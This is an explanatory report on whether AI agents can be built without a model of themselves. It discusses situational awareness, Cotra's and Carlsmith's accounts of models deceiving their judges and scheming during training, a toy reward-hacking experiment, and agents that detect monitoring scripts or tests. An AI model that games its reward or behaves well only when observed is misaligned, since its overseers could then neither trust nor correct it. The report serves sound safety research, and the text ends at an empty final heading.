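# Why tasks about AI systems and computing environments force an agent to model itself

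## The proposal to build an AI that leaves itself out of its picture of the world

In AI safety research, self-omission is the aim of designing a capable AI system that knows a great deal about the world but has no picture of itself, of what it may do, or of who watches it. The hope is that such a system could do useful work but be unable to plot against the people who run it. Whether this is realistic depends on the work. A system that searches for new battery materials can perhaps manage without any idea of itself. This is harder in AI research, cybersecurity and software operations (keeping programs and servers running), because these jobs are about AI systems and the computers they run on, and the system doing the job is itself an AI system.

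### How an AI agent works

An AI agent today usually consists of a large language model and ordinary software around it, called the harness. The model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and by itself it can only write. The harness passes inputs to the model, runs the commands the model writes and limits what the model can do. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans towards a goal, adapt over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little to no human oversight.

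*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, such as adding a diagram to a project's documentation. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which reads its own earlier request together with the result. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute when it grows too long.

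Two features of this arrangement, permissions and monitoring, matter for self-omission. Permissions are the actions the computing environment allows an agent's account to perform. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex can start in a read-only mode or in one that lets it write inside the project's folder and ask a person for approval when it needs more access. Monitoring means that software or people record and review what an agent does.

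According to Bolin, Codex's harness starts the model with a prompt that describes the agent's access to files and the network, lists the folders it may write to, explains when to ask the user, and names the folder it is working in. If the user changes these settings partway through, the harness adds a message with the new ones. Ordinary practice is therefore the opposite of what the proposal recommends, presumably because an agent informed of its permissions wastes fewer steps on commands that will fail.

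A world model is whatever inside a system lets it predict what will happen, including what follows from an action. The self-model is the part that represents the system's own abilities, limits and situation. It can be as small as the belief that a certain process cannot write to a certain folder, provided that the agent takes the process to be itself. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) reserves the phrase "self modeling" for the last of five levels. At the first level, a system can identify itself as an AI. At the second, it can tell a test from real use. At the third, it understands its own training, and at the fourth, it reasons about what its outputs will mean for its own future. Only at the fifth does it predict its own behaviour and model the limits of its reasoning. An agent doing practical work does not have to reach these levels in order. For example, when it judges whether a file is too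 long for its context window, it models one of its own limits without considering its future.

### Why anyone would want the agent left out

The safety motive starts from situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of what it is and what its circumstances are, and its use of that knowledge. Most later writers start from the account in Cotra (2022), *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which treats situational awareness as a cluster of skills: making predictions about oneself as distinct from the rest of the world, understanding the forces that shaped oneself, knowing one's position relative to actors who may have power over oneself, and seeing how one's actions affect those actors. These skills come in degrees. A background character in a video game shows no sign of knowing that a world exists outside the game. GPT-3, a language model from 2020,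 had learned that language models and OpenAI exist, but could not consistently predict text about its own design and training. Dogs do better than GPT-3 in one respect, because they seem to understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking.

Cotra worries about the far end of that range. She imagines a company that trains a model, Alex, on many kinds of tasks and rewards it largely according to how human judges rate the results. The judges make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. If Alex understands that it is in training and knows roughly how its judges think, it can earn the most reward by always looking safe and going against their intent wherever they will not notice. Extra safety tests shift this incentive towards working out which situations are tests, rather than removing it. Cotra says that the story is a simplification, and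 she assumes that the company takes only the most obvious precautions.

Building an AI that leaves itself out of its picture of the world would be one of the less obvious safety measures. A system that has no representation of its training or its monitors cannot plan around them.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists what a model needs before it can scheme, which means faking good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. The model must be situationally aware, it must care about what happens after the current training episode ends, and it must aim at reward because it believes that reward now will help it, or other AIs, to get power later. A designer who could reliably remove situational awareness would not have to determine whether the model meets the other two requirements, which concern its goals and are harder to inspect.

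Carlsmith then divides situational awareness into two kinds, and the whole dispute depends on the difference between them. General information about the world includes how machine learning works. Self-locating information concerns the model's own place in that world, such as the fact that it is this model, in training at this laboratory, on this reward. The part of the first kind that concerns AI systems like the agent can be called knowledge of the type, and the second kind self-locating knowledge. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming, draws the same distinction between third-party and first-party understanding. Behaving differently because it is itself under evaluation takes more than a model's knowing how people evaluate language models in general. Carlsmith adds a caution that somewhat weakens the case for self-omission. Scheming may need very little self-locating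 knowledge, because a model could decide that, whoever it is and whatever the date, doing well in training will probably serve its goals, so hiding the laboratory's name and the time of day would not be enough to prevent it.

Developers already rely on models' lack of situational awareness in their safety arguments, though so far as an inability rather than a design choice. One Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) rests partly on tests that its models fail. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers found that the tests moderately support the narrow claim that the models do not reliably discover and exploit hidden constraints in those particular tasks. The tests only weakly support the broader claim that the models lack basic situational awareness, because a model could fail the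 same tasks by giving up early or handling tools badly.

An inability of this kind may also not last. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge this involves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on situational awareness as conflicted, mainly because a model that recognises a public benchmark may only be remembering it. However, the studies it reviews date from 2024 and 2025 and cover older models. Researchers now also test for the knowledge an AI would lack if it left itself out of its picture of the world. One task in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) checks whether a model can identify a monitoring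 script in its environment.

### The behaviorist genie and the epistemic exclusion

Several proposals aim to keep an AI system ignorant of itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would only compute probabilities for answers to questions and would have no situational awareness. Steven Byrnes has sketched a "self-unaware" oracle that would not recognise itself in its own world model. Two older versions had appeared on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, by the end of 2015.

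The more general of the two is the epistemic exclusion. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines it as a limitation that prevents an AI from modeling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or restricts it to a set of models of that part that cannot reach the best possible predictions. Ideally the exclusion would be "reflectively stable", meaning that the AI would not want to undo it even if it could rewrite itself. Yudkowsky noted that nobody had investigated how to build such an exclusion.

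Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* applies the idea to minds. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks on command, and the behaviorist kind may model minds only with models from an approved list. The name recalls B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which left out what goes on inside people's heads. The restriction covers human minds and possibly the AI's own. It is meant to keep the AI from manipulating its programmers, improving itself without limit, modeling distant hostile superintelligences, and simulating people in such detail that the simulations are themselves persons whom it can wrong.

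Arbital describes two routes to such a system. In one, the AI itself detects when a problem might turn into modelling a mind, and hands it to the permitted class of models. In the other, the makers know every algorithm in the system, it cannot improve itself, and people must approve each new subject before the system thinks about it. The second route requires a great deal of supervision. According to the entry, the system might request a new human-modelling domain once per second, and someone would have to check every request.

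According to the entry, an AI that understood material objects and technology extremely well, and minds hardly at all, could still achieve important things. But limits on its understanding of cognitive science, other minds, its programmers and itself would rule out obvious ways of using it to help build AI. The earliest statement of the idea thus already gave up the AI's help with a good part of AI research. The entry doesn't discuss permissions or logs. A ban on modelling minds covers the people who watch an agent, and perhaps the agent's own reasoning, but not a file that records every command. A present-day agent that left itself out of its picture of the world would therefore have to omit things that the genie's designers never had to consider.

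The idea later reappeared in a work of fiction, in a list of principles for a limited AI that a civilisation might have to build in an emergency. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reprints the list, and *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* credits the framing to Yudkowsky. One principle is that the AI should work out only what it needs to know for its task and, ideally, keep different fields of knowledge separate. For example, it should not reason about its operators while it designs a tool for handling molecules. This is again a physical example, in which the two subjects are fairly easy to separate.

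Yudkowsky himself raised the main objection in the 2015 entry, which is that most facts are linked to a significant number of other facts. He asks how one could build a very good mathematician that never knew or cared whether 333 is a prime number. It is not prime, and there are many ways to find this out. For example, a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine, which is the basis of the old check called "casting out nines". The digits of 333 add up to 9, so 333 is divisible by nine. The mathematician would have to skip this check for 333, and it would have to fail when asked to calculate 3 times (100 + 10 + 1). It also could not compare the count of primes up to 332 with the count up to 333, because finding them equal would reveal that 333 is not prime.

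Yudkowsky's other example is an AI that predicts everything well except the contents of your basement. An AI under pressure to predict accurately would probably build something that was not technically a model of the basement but played the same role. Similarly, an agent forbidden to represent itself might come to represent "the process that runs whenever a command appears in this log" and predict that process very well. Yudkowsky softens his objection at the end, noting that people want exclusions for practical reasons, which may require only a good-enough exclusion rather than perfect knowledge on one side of the line and none on the other.

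In a comment beneath Arbital's entry on the behaviorist genie, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the concept too improbable to be worth thinking about until more urgent problems ran out. He would be shocked if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety, which would take an unusually well-coordinated world where every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. If an AI is more or less under control but becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people, he argued, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause harm some other way. The first objection matters more for some jobs than others, since the loss of efficacy may be small in chemistry and ruinous in AI research. The second applies wherever an AI is built to leave itself out of its world model, and is a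 reason to treat its ignorance as one safeguard among several.

### The argument in premises

The case against self-omission for a particular job runs as follows.

1. Doing the job well depends on certain facts.
2. Some of those facts are about the agent itself or about AI systems of its kind.
3. An agent without those facts either fails at the job or works them out from the material that the job puts in front of it.
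4. So the job and self-omission conflict: an agent that does the job well will not stay ignorant of itself.

In software operations, the dispute is mostly over the first premise. Carlsmith illustrates the intuition for it with a robot butler, which has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, and has to know its own abilities to judge which tasks it can take on. He thinks much of this carries over to an assistant that works on a user's computer. The reply is that a job can depend on a fact the agent doesn't need to know. The harness or a person may check what the agent's account is allowed to do and pass on only the requests that will succeed. Carlsmith grants that the need for situational awareness is less clear in coding, and he recommends exploring how far developers can avoid it, although he does not want to rely on their success.

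For cybersecurity, the second premise is the doubtful one. A flaw in a web server concerns only the server, and Carlsmith lists patching security vulnerabilities among the tasks that may not need situational awareness. The premise is more plausible when the attacker or the target is itself an AI agent. For much of chemistry or pure mathematics, the premise looks false, so the argument does not apply.

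The first two premises are hard to deny for AI research. Cotra points out that such work includes designing and training models much like the one doing the work, writing their reward signals, and building the pages where human judges rate them. The third premise is an open question. Cotra argues that a capable model would work around missing information, and that censoring every usable clue would "dramatically curtail its economic value". *Connecting the Dots* (2024) offers experimental support for the general point. It tested whether language models can recover a fact that their training data never states, using hints spread over many documents. One model correctly identified an unnamed city as Paris, and others that had seen only the outcomes of single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. But these are small facts, and neither is about the model itself.

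Whether AI research conflicts with self-omission also depends on how much the agent is supposed to leave out. The behaviorist genie would avoid detailed models of AI minds as well as human ones, so detailed knowledge of how AI systems think would already violate that design. A narrower design would permit such knowledge and exclude only the agent itself, so a conflict would arise only if the agent recognised itself among the systems it studies. Carlsmith expects that advanced systems will tend to do this unless someone works to prevent it, but he finds the case for it "somewhat less clear" than the case for general knowledge.

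## How to test whether a task needs facts about the agent

People say that a system "models itself" when it has any of several kinds of knowledge, and a task may need one kind without the others. Suppose a company uses an agent to release its software, and the agent's commands run under an account named deploy-7. The agent may know that AI agents usually work under accounts with limited rights. This is knowledge about its type of system, which it could have learned from a textbook. It may also have read in the company's records that deploy-7 lacks the role required to release software. If it doesn't know which account is its own, this is only third-person knowledge of the agent. Self-locating knowledge is knowing that deploy-7 is its own account, and only an agent that has it will expect its own release command to fail.

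*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the last step with a hypothetical in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with severe amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take medicine every day for a serious condition. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, the paper's definition of situational awareness requires a model to know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, to be able to recognise which of these stages it is in, and to hold all this as knowledge about itself.

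### Perry's shopper and Lewis's two gods

Philosophers worked on this difference long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker each time he went around the counter, but he never caught anyone. Eventually he realised that the sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it.

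Perry had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he formed a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess". He argues that no name or description can replace the "I" in this explanation. The belief that John Perry is making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and he would need "I" to express that belief too. He calls words that cannot be replaced in this way essential indexicals. An indexical is a word like "I", "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when.

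In a variant of the story, there are mirrors at the ends of the counter. Perry sees a man with a torn sack in a mirror and correctly believes that this man is making a mess. The man is Perry, so Perry has a true belief about himself, but he doesn't realize the man is him and would walk faster to catch him. An agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it is looking for whatever is filling up a disk, and each of its searches adds lines to a log on that disk. It may correctly identify process 4127 as the one filling the disk without realizing that process 4127 is the agent itself, and so search harder for the cause, which makes the log even longer.

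Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, but it would not be a new fact about the world. Lewis concludes that some knowledge consists in ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. He calls this knowledge *de se* ("of oneself").

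Lewis's gods are encouraging for anyone who wants to build an AI that leaves itself out of its model of the world, since they show that it is at least possible to know everything about the world without knowing one's own place in it. Lewis adds that this ignorance doesn't damage the rest of what one knows. A map without a dot marked "location of this map" doesn't give a false picture of the countryside, unlike a map without the railways. This answers part of Yudkowsky's worry about the mathematician and the number 333. Whether 333 is prime follows from other facts about numbers, but an agent's own place in the world doesn't follow from any set of general facts about the world, however large.

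However, an agent at work is in a different position from the gods. Lewis suggests that they may be unable to locate themselves because they see every part of their world equally well. He also discusses Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac from an earlier paper of Perry's, who is lost in the Stanford library and reads both his own biography and a detailed account of the building. Reading alone cannot tell Lingens who he is. But he can also see what is around him, and the books may eventually convince him that exactly one person is in surroundings like these, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five on floor six. An agent that reads the company's records and sees the results of its own commands has both of the things Lingens needs. On most systems, one standard command prints the name of the current account. (Whether language models in fact draw such conclusions is a separate question,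 which needs experiments.)

Some philosophers doubt that indexicals matter so much. Ruth Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), denies that acting generally requires taking account of the relation between "I" and the person it refers to. Other critics treat the puzzle as a case of Gottlob Frege's older puzzle about names, in which a person can believe something of the morning star but not of the evening star, although both are Venus. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that more objective information can settle Frege's cases but not, by itself, cases like Perry's.

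Much of what an agent would need to know about itself can be built into its setup or replaced by an ordinary fact about cause and effect. A thermostat heats the room it is in without representing which room that is, because an engineer has connected it to the right boiler. Similarly, if a harness runs every command under deploy-7, the agent doesn't have to work out which account is its own. In the disk example, the agent could stop in time if it knew only the general fact that searches of this sort lengthen the log. But if the agent had to decide which running processes to shut down, its setup wouldn't prevent it from choosing its own without a list of protected processes.

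### Where Carlsmith draws the line

Carlsmith's distinction between general and self-locating information is coarser than the one above. He adapted it from José Luis Ricón, who complained on his blog, Nintil, in 2023 that accounts of situational awareness mixed a good model of the world with a model of the agent as a thing in that world. Ricón pointed out that GPT-4 could explain how language models work, but he counted this only as knowledge about the world. He thought a system would be dangerous if it knew that it was a language model on certain servers and that people could make more copies of it.

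A system can also hold Carlsmith's examples of self-locating information in third-person form. It might know that a certain laboratory is training a model without knowing that it is that model. Carlsmith touches on this when he considers a model that produces the sentence "I am GPT-4" but may have learned it merely as the right response to a certain question. He is reluctant to rely on this possibility. If the sentence fits into the rest of the model's behaviour as smoothly as real understanding would, he thinks we should assume by default that the model has something like real understanding.

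This makes self-location hard to test by asking questions. Perry imagines giving a lost hiker a true-or-false exam before and after he works out where he is. The hiker's answer to "Mt. Tallac is higher than either of the Maggie Peaks" stays the same, and only his answers to sentences such as "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me" change. Similarly, an exam about deploy-7 would not show whether an agent knows that deploy-7 is its own account. An exam with "I" in the questions could show this, but the agent may have memorised the answers.

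Berglund and colleagues therefore define the self-locating condition by what a model does. Roughly, whenever the model knows that a certain output would earn it the highest reward, it must produce that output. They do not claim that this is a particularly good formalisation, and it has an obvious gap: a model that knew what it was but did not care about reward would fail the condition. Looking at actions is still sensible. If learning that deploy-7 has lost a role changes which commands the agent issues, the agent is treating deploy-7 as itself, or something in how it is built has the same effect.

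### What a fact is worth

To find out whether a job needs a fact about the agent, one can ask whether knowing the fact would change the best action, and by how much the result would improve. Decision theorists call this the value of information, and the idea goes back to Ronald Howard in 1966. Let F be the fact, a an action, and U the worth of the outcome to the people who want the job done. E stands for an average weighted by probability. The fact is then worth

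E[max over a of E(U given a, F)] − max over a of E(U given a).

The first term is the job's average yield if the agent learns F and then takes the best action given F. The subtracted term is the yield if the agent has to choose without knowing F.

In the release job, F is whether the agent's account has the role. The agent can release the software directly or ask a person to do it. A direct release is worth 10 if the account has the role. If it does not, the release stops halfway and someone has to clean up, which is worth −4. Asking a person works in either case but takes time, so it is worth 6. The chance that the account has the role is 0.6.

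| | Has the role (0.6) | Lacks the role (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release directly | 10 | −4 | 4.4 |
| Ask a person | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Learn F, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8.4 |

Without the fact, the agent should ask and get 6. With it, the average is 8.4, so the fact is worth 2.4.

That figure depends heavily on how uncertain the agent was to begin with. If the chance of having the role were 0.95, the agent would release, and the fact would be worth only 0.5. The fact is worth the most, about 2.9, when the chance is about 0.71, where releasing and asking look equally good. If a person could do the release as well and as fast as the agent, the fact would be worth nothing, because asking would always be at least as good.

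In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) state the test using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker can see whatever the arrow comes from. A fact has value if adding an arrow from it to the decision raises the best achievable result. They prove a rule for telling from the diagram whether a fact could have value. It cannot if, given what the decision-maker already sees, it adds no information about the outcomes that the decision affects. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), gives the example of a fitness tracker that recommends how much to eat. If the tracker already has a step count, an estimate of the distance walked based only on that count is useless to it. Similarly, an agent with a complete list of the releases it can make gains nothing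 by learning the name of its role.

Everitt and colleagues' version of the test requires that the decision not influence F, so the test needs some care when F is a fact about the agent. Whether the account had the role this morning qualifies, but how much memory the agent will have left after the release does not, because that depends on its decision. To predict how its actions will affect the remaining memory, the agent needs a world model and not just a report of a fact.

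A designer can also easily hide a fact from an agent but leave its effects visible. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grades. The program never sees anyone's race, but it sees the school, so the best predictions still vary with race. They no longer do if the school is hidden too. An agent's role similarly affects the error messages it gets, so a designer who hides the role but shows the messages should expect the agent's behaviour to still depend on the role.

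A low value can mislead for a related reason. Suppose the computer now refuses an improper release cleanly, so the agent can try first and ask a person if refused, with a short delay that lowers the payoff by 0.5. Trying first yields 10 with probability 0.6 and 5.5 with probability 0.4, or 8.2 on average. Knowing F in advance now adds only 0.2, but the job still depends on F, because the agent gets its 8.2 by finding out along the way whether it has the role. Everitt and colleagues analyse single decisions, so applying their test here requires treating the whole plan ("try, then ask if refused") as one choice.

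The numbers are for comparing options within one job. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the gain in expected utility to compare information across different decisions when attitudes to risk matter. So a fact worth 2.4 in the release job is not necessarily more important than a fact worth 1 in a job where failure would be catastrophic.

The result also depends on whose interests U represents. Knowing whether today's session is a safety test is worth nothing to an agent that simply wants to do the release well, because the best release is the same either way, but it is worth a great deal to an agent that wants to behave well only under observation. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a language model with up to 1 point for a cheerful answer and a hidden bonus of 10 for answering in German. The questions were in English, so the model was very unlikely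 to discover the bonus by chance. Some copies of the model had been trained on text saying that Pangolin, the fictitious chatbot the model then had to imitate, answers in German. This revealed how to get a reward about ten times larger than honest work could earn, and the researchers report that it led to a toy version of reward hacking (earning reward in a way that the designers did not intend). The model was a small one from 2023, and the text described a chatbot, not the model itself. Still, the case suggests first withholding facts that would help an agent cheat but do little to help it do the job.

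### When the system needs the fact and the agent does not

So far the agent has made the choice. Suppose instead that the company installs a credential broker, separate software that holds the access rights and carries out approved requests. The agent sends the broker a request to release the new version, and the broker checks whether the account has the role. If it does, the broker releases the software, which is worth 10. If not, the broker passes the request to a person, which is worth 6. The average is again 8.4, even though the agent has learned nothing about its role.

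The fact is still worth 2.4 to the system as a whole, because a broker without it could do no better than 6. It is now worth nothing to the agent, since sending the request is the best action either way. So one has to apply the test twice, once to the whole system and once to the agent alone. In this example, the first two premises of the case against self-omission are true of the system, but they don't imply that the agent has to know the facts.

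This works only if the broker gives the agent the same reply whether or not the role is there. If it answers "done" within a second when the role is there and "waiting for approval" when it is not, the agent can tell which case it is in. Brokers also take effort to build and run. If that effort were equivalent to losing 0.5 on every release, the average would fall to 7.9, and the company would be giving up that 0.5 to keep the agent from knowing whether the role is there.

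A broker is much less help when the agent must plan around the fact. In the release job there are only two options, and both are ready before anyone looks up the role. Suppose instead that the agent must design a way to move a large database to new machines. The right design depends on how much memory its jobs may use, how long they may run before the computer stops them, and whether its account can create temporary tables. Ten such facts, each with two possible answers, give 1,024 combinations. An agent that knew none of them could write a design for every combination and let the broker choose, but that would be far too much work. It could also submit designs one at a time until one was accepted. If only one of 100 candidate designs fits the limits, and the agent cannot tell which, it will submit about 50 on average, and from every refusal it will learn something about the limits that it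 was not supposed to know. The broker could write the design itself, but then the broker would be the capable planner that knows what it can and cannot do.

However, the agent may need these facts only in third-person form. The company can specify that the move must fit into a certain amount of memory and create no temporary tables, without telling the agent that its own account will carry out the move. Similarly, an architect can design a building around the reach of a particular crane without being its operator.

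Self-locating knowledge is useful when the right action depends on which of several things the agent is. Suppose three copies of an agent share a job and have all read the same plan, in which copy A takes the first third of the files, copy B the second and copy C the last. Each copy knows the whole plan but, like Lewis's gods, doesn't know which one it is, and it can't start until it does. Here, too, software can sometimes solve the problem by giving each copy only its own files and no plan, as long as the copies don't have to coordinate along the way.

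### Subject and setting self-reference

A task can involve facts about the agent in two ways. In subject self-reference, the task's subject includes AI systems of the agent's kind, or the agent itself. In setting self-reference, the agent's own permissions, resources or traces affect how the work goes, whatever the task is about. Studying printed transcripts of a language model's mistakes, without tools, involves almost only subject self-reference. Restarting a web shop's server involves almost only setting self-reference. An agent that trains its own successor on the computers it runs on faces both kinds, and an agent that proves theorems on paper faces neither.

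Each kind of self-reference can have one of three grades for a given job. It is absent if facts of that kind are of no use, even to the system as a whole. It is removable with a loss if the facts are useful to the system, but a broker, a person or a well-written specification can use them on the agent's behalf. The loss is how much less the job yields under that arrangement than with an informed agent. Self-reference is not removable if every known arrangement either lets the agent learn the facts or makes the job no longer worth giving to it. This report introduces the grading as a working tool, and nobody has tested whether two people would grade the same job alike.

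The release job has no subject self-reference, provided that the software being released is not an AI system. Its setting self-reference can be removed with the broker described above, at a cost of 0.5. For the database, third-person knowledge of the limits is probably not removable, since the agent cannot produce a sensible design without it, but self-locating knowledge can be removed by careful wording. Each grade should therefore be labeled with the kind of knowledge it refers to. Otherwise, someone who hears that self-reference in a job is "not removable" might conclude that the agent must know what it is, when it only needs a list of limits.

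"Not removable" is also the grade most open to revision, because it depends on nobody having found a workable arrangement so far. A more practical broker could move a job into the grade below, and an agent that gets better at drawing conclusions from error messages and delays could move it back.

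## Why an environment that contains the agent's own computer differs from a chessboard

A chess program needs the rules, the position and some information about how good players reply. The computer that runs it isn't on the board, so no move can damage that computer, and the position stays the same however much memory the program uses. The program does have to manage its time, but a fixed rule for dividing it up is enough. By contrast, an agent that looks after a server may have its own process and files on that machine. People often cite two mathematical results to show that a successful agent must have a model of its environment, but neither result shows that an agent whose environment is a server must have a model of itself.

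### What the theorems about models prove

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, study regulators, meaning anything that responds to events in a system so as to keep the outcome steady. Their examples include an airport's control tower and a hunter shooting at a pheasant. Each outcome z depends on one event in the system and one response from the regulator. The best regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes,

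H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as small as possible. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same event. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other, in the right direction, makes the outcomes' probabilities more unequal and so lowers the entropy, which means the regulator was not the best. For the best regulator, all the responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so a designer can keep one of them and drop the rest.

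Conant and Ashby count the resulting function from events to responses as a model of the system, which is a very weak sense of the word. A bolted window keeps out the draught whatever the wind does, so the function that assigns "bolted" to every wind meets their definition, though studying the bolt would teach nobody anything about the wind. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading its author has seen on any mathematics paper. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition covers even systems that use no internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that do their tasks without any apparent model. They prove a different result, about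 how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates successfully.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger result. It defines an agent as a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a series of subgoals that the agent must reach in order, or a choice between such series, and its depth n is the number of subgoals. The proof assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving between states must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other.

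Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P that a certain action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with some unknown probability P. An experimenter asks the agent to choose between two goals, having the lamp light at most 30 times in 100 presses or having it light more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so the experimenter can estimate P by repeating the question with other thresholds. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.11 for an agent that is competent up to depth 51, and about 0.03 at depth 501.

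Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the very next state need not have learned these probabilities. However, their method still worked fairly well in a small simulated environment with agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to less general agents.

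The bound also allows large gaps in the model. For an event with probability 0.001, the permitted error at depth 51 is about 0.007, so a competent agent could behave as if the event never happened. Running out of memory on a well-run server might be such an event.

Neither theorem puts the agent inside its environment. Conant and Ashby separate the regulator from "the rest of the system", and Richens and colleagues treat the agent as a rule that keeps returning actions whatever happens. The environment's states could be extended to include the agent's process and memory use, and a competent agent would then have to model these like everything else. But once the agent's process has stopped, none of its actions can restart it, so some states can no longer be reached from others and the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply as it stands.

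### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. No computer could carry out this procedure exactly, but every environment AIXI considers is computable, so none of them can contain AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that the same problem arises if the environment contains another AIXI agent. The true environment is then outside the set AIXI considers, and guarantees that assume otherwise no longer apply.

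Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite how it chooses actions. Suppose AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot it controls, and an anvil hangs above the robot. AIXI can predict that bad observations will follow if the anvil falls, or even that the observations will stop. But it can't represent the reason, which is that the anvil has crushed the computer that chose its actions. If it has never seen anything similar, it might drop the anvil just to see what happens. Writers on AIXI call this the anvil problem.

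An obvious repair is to let AIXI treat its own actions as products of the same laws that produce its observations. According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers have usually assumed that this fails, but nobody had proved it. They show that the repaired agent can fail to learn even an environment that repeats each action back to it, but only if an adversary picks the actions, and the agent might never pick such actions itself. They also show that the agent eventually learns any deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Another variant, reflective AIXI, can consider environments that contain agents like itself, though it still needs unlimited computing power.

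*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an agent embedded if it is part of the environment it acts on. The paper contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Alexei can hold the entire game in his mind, never has to think about himself, and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store a detailed model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so events can change her, and she has no clear boundary where her inputs and outputs begin.

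Defenders of models like AIXI reply that a strict separation between agent and environment is mostly harmless. For much of history, people believed that their souls were separate from their bodies, and they still avoided falling objects. An agent could also learn from small accidents. If engineers briefly disturb its hardware and its actions come out wrong, it has evidence that such events interfere with its actions, and it can avoid them without thinking of the hardware as itself. Critics answer that inputs and outputs are only people's descriptions of matter, not part of physics itself, and that an agent can't learn from an accident that destroys it.

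I/O channels, the fixed routes by which inputs and outputs pass, usually describe today's agents well. But the harness, the program that carries text to and from the model, also runs on a computer. If the agent's commands run on that same computer, one of them can shut the harness down. A company can prevent this by running the harness on a separate machine that the agent's commands can't reach. The server where the commands run is then more like a chessboard, although the commands still use its memory and disk space.

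### A server with 16 gigabytes of memory

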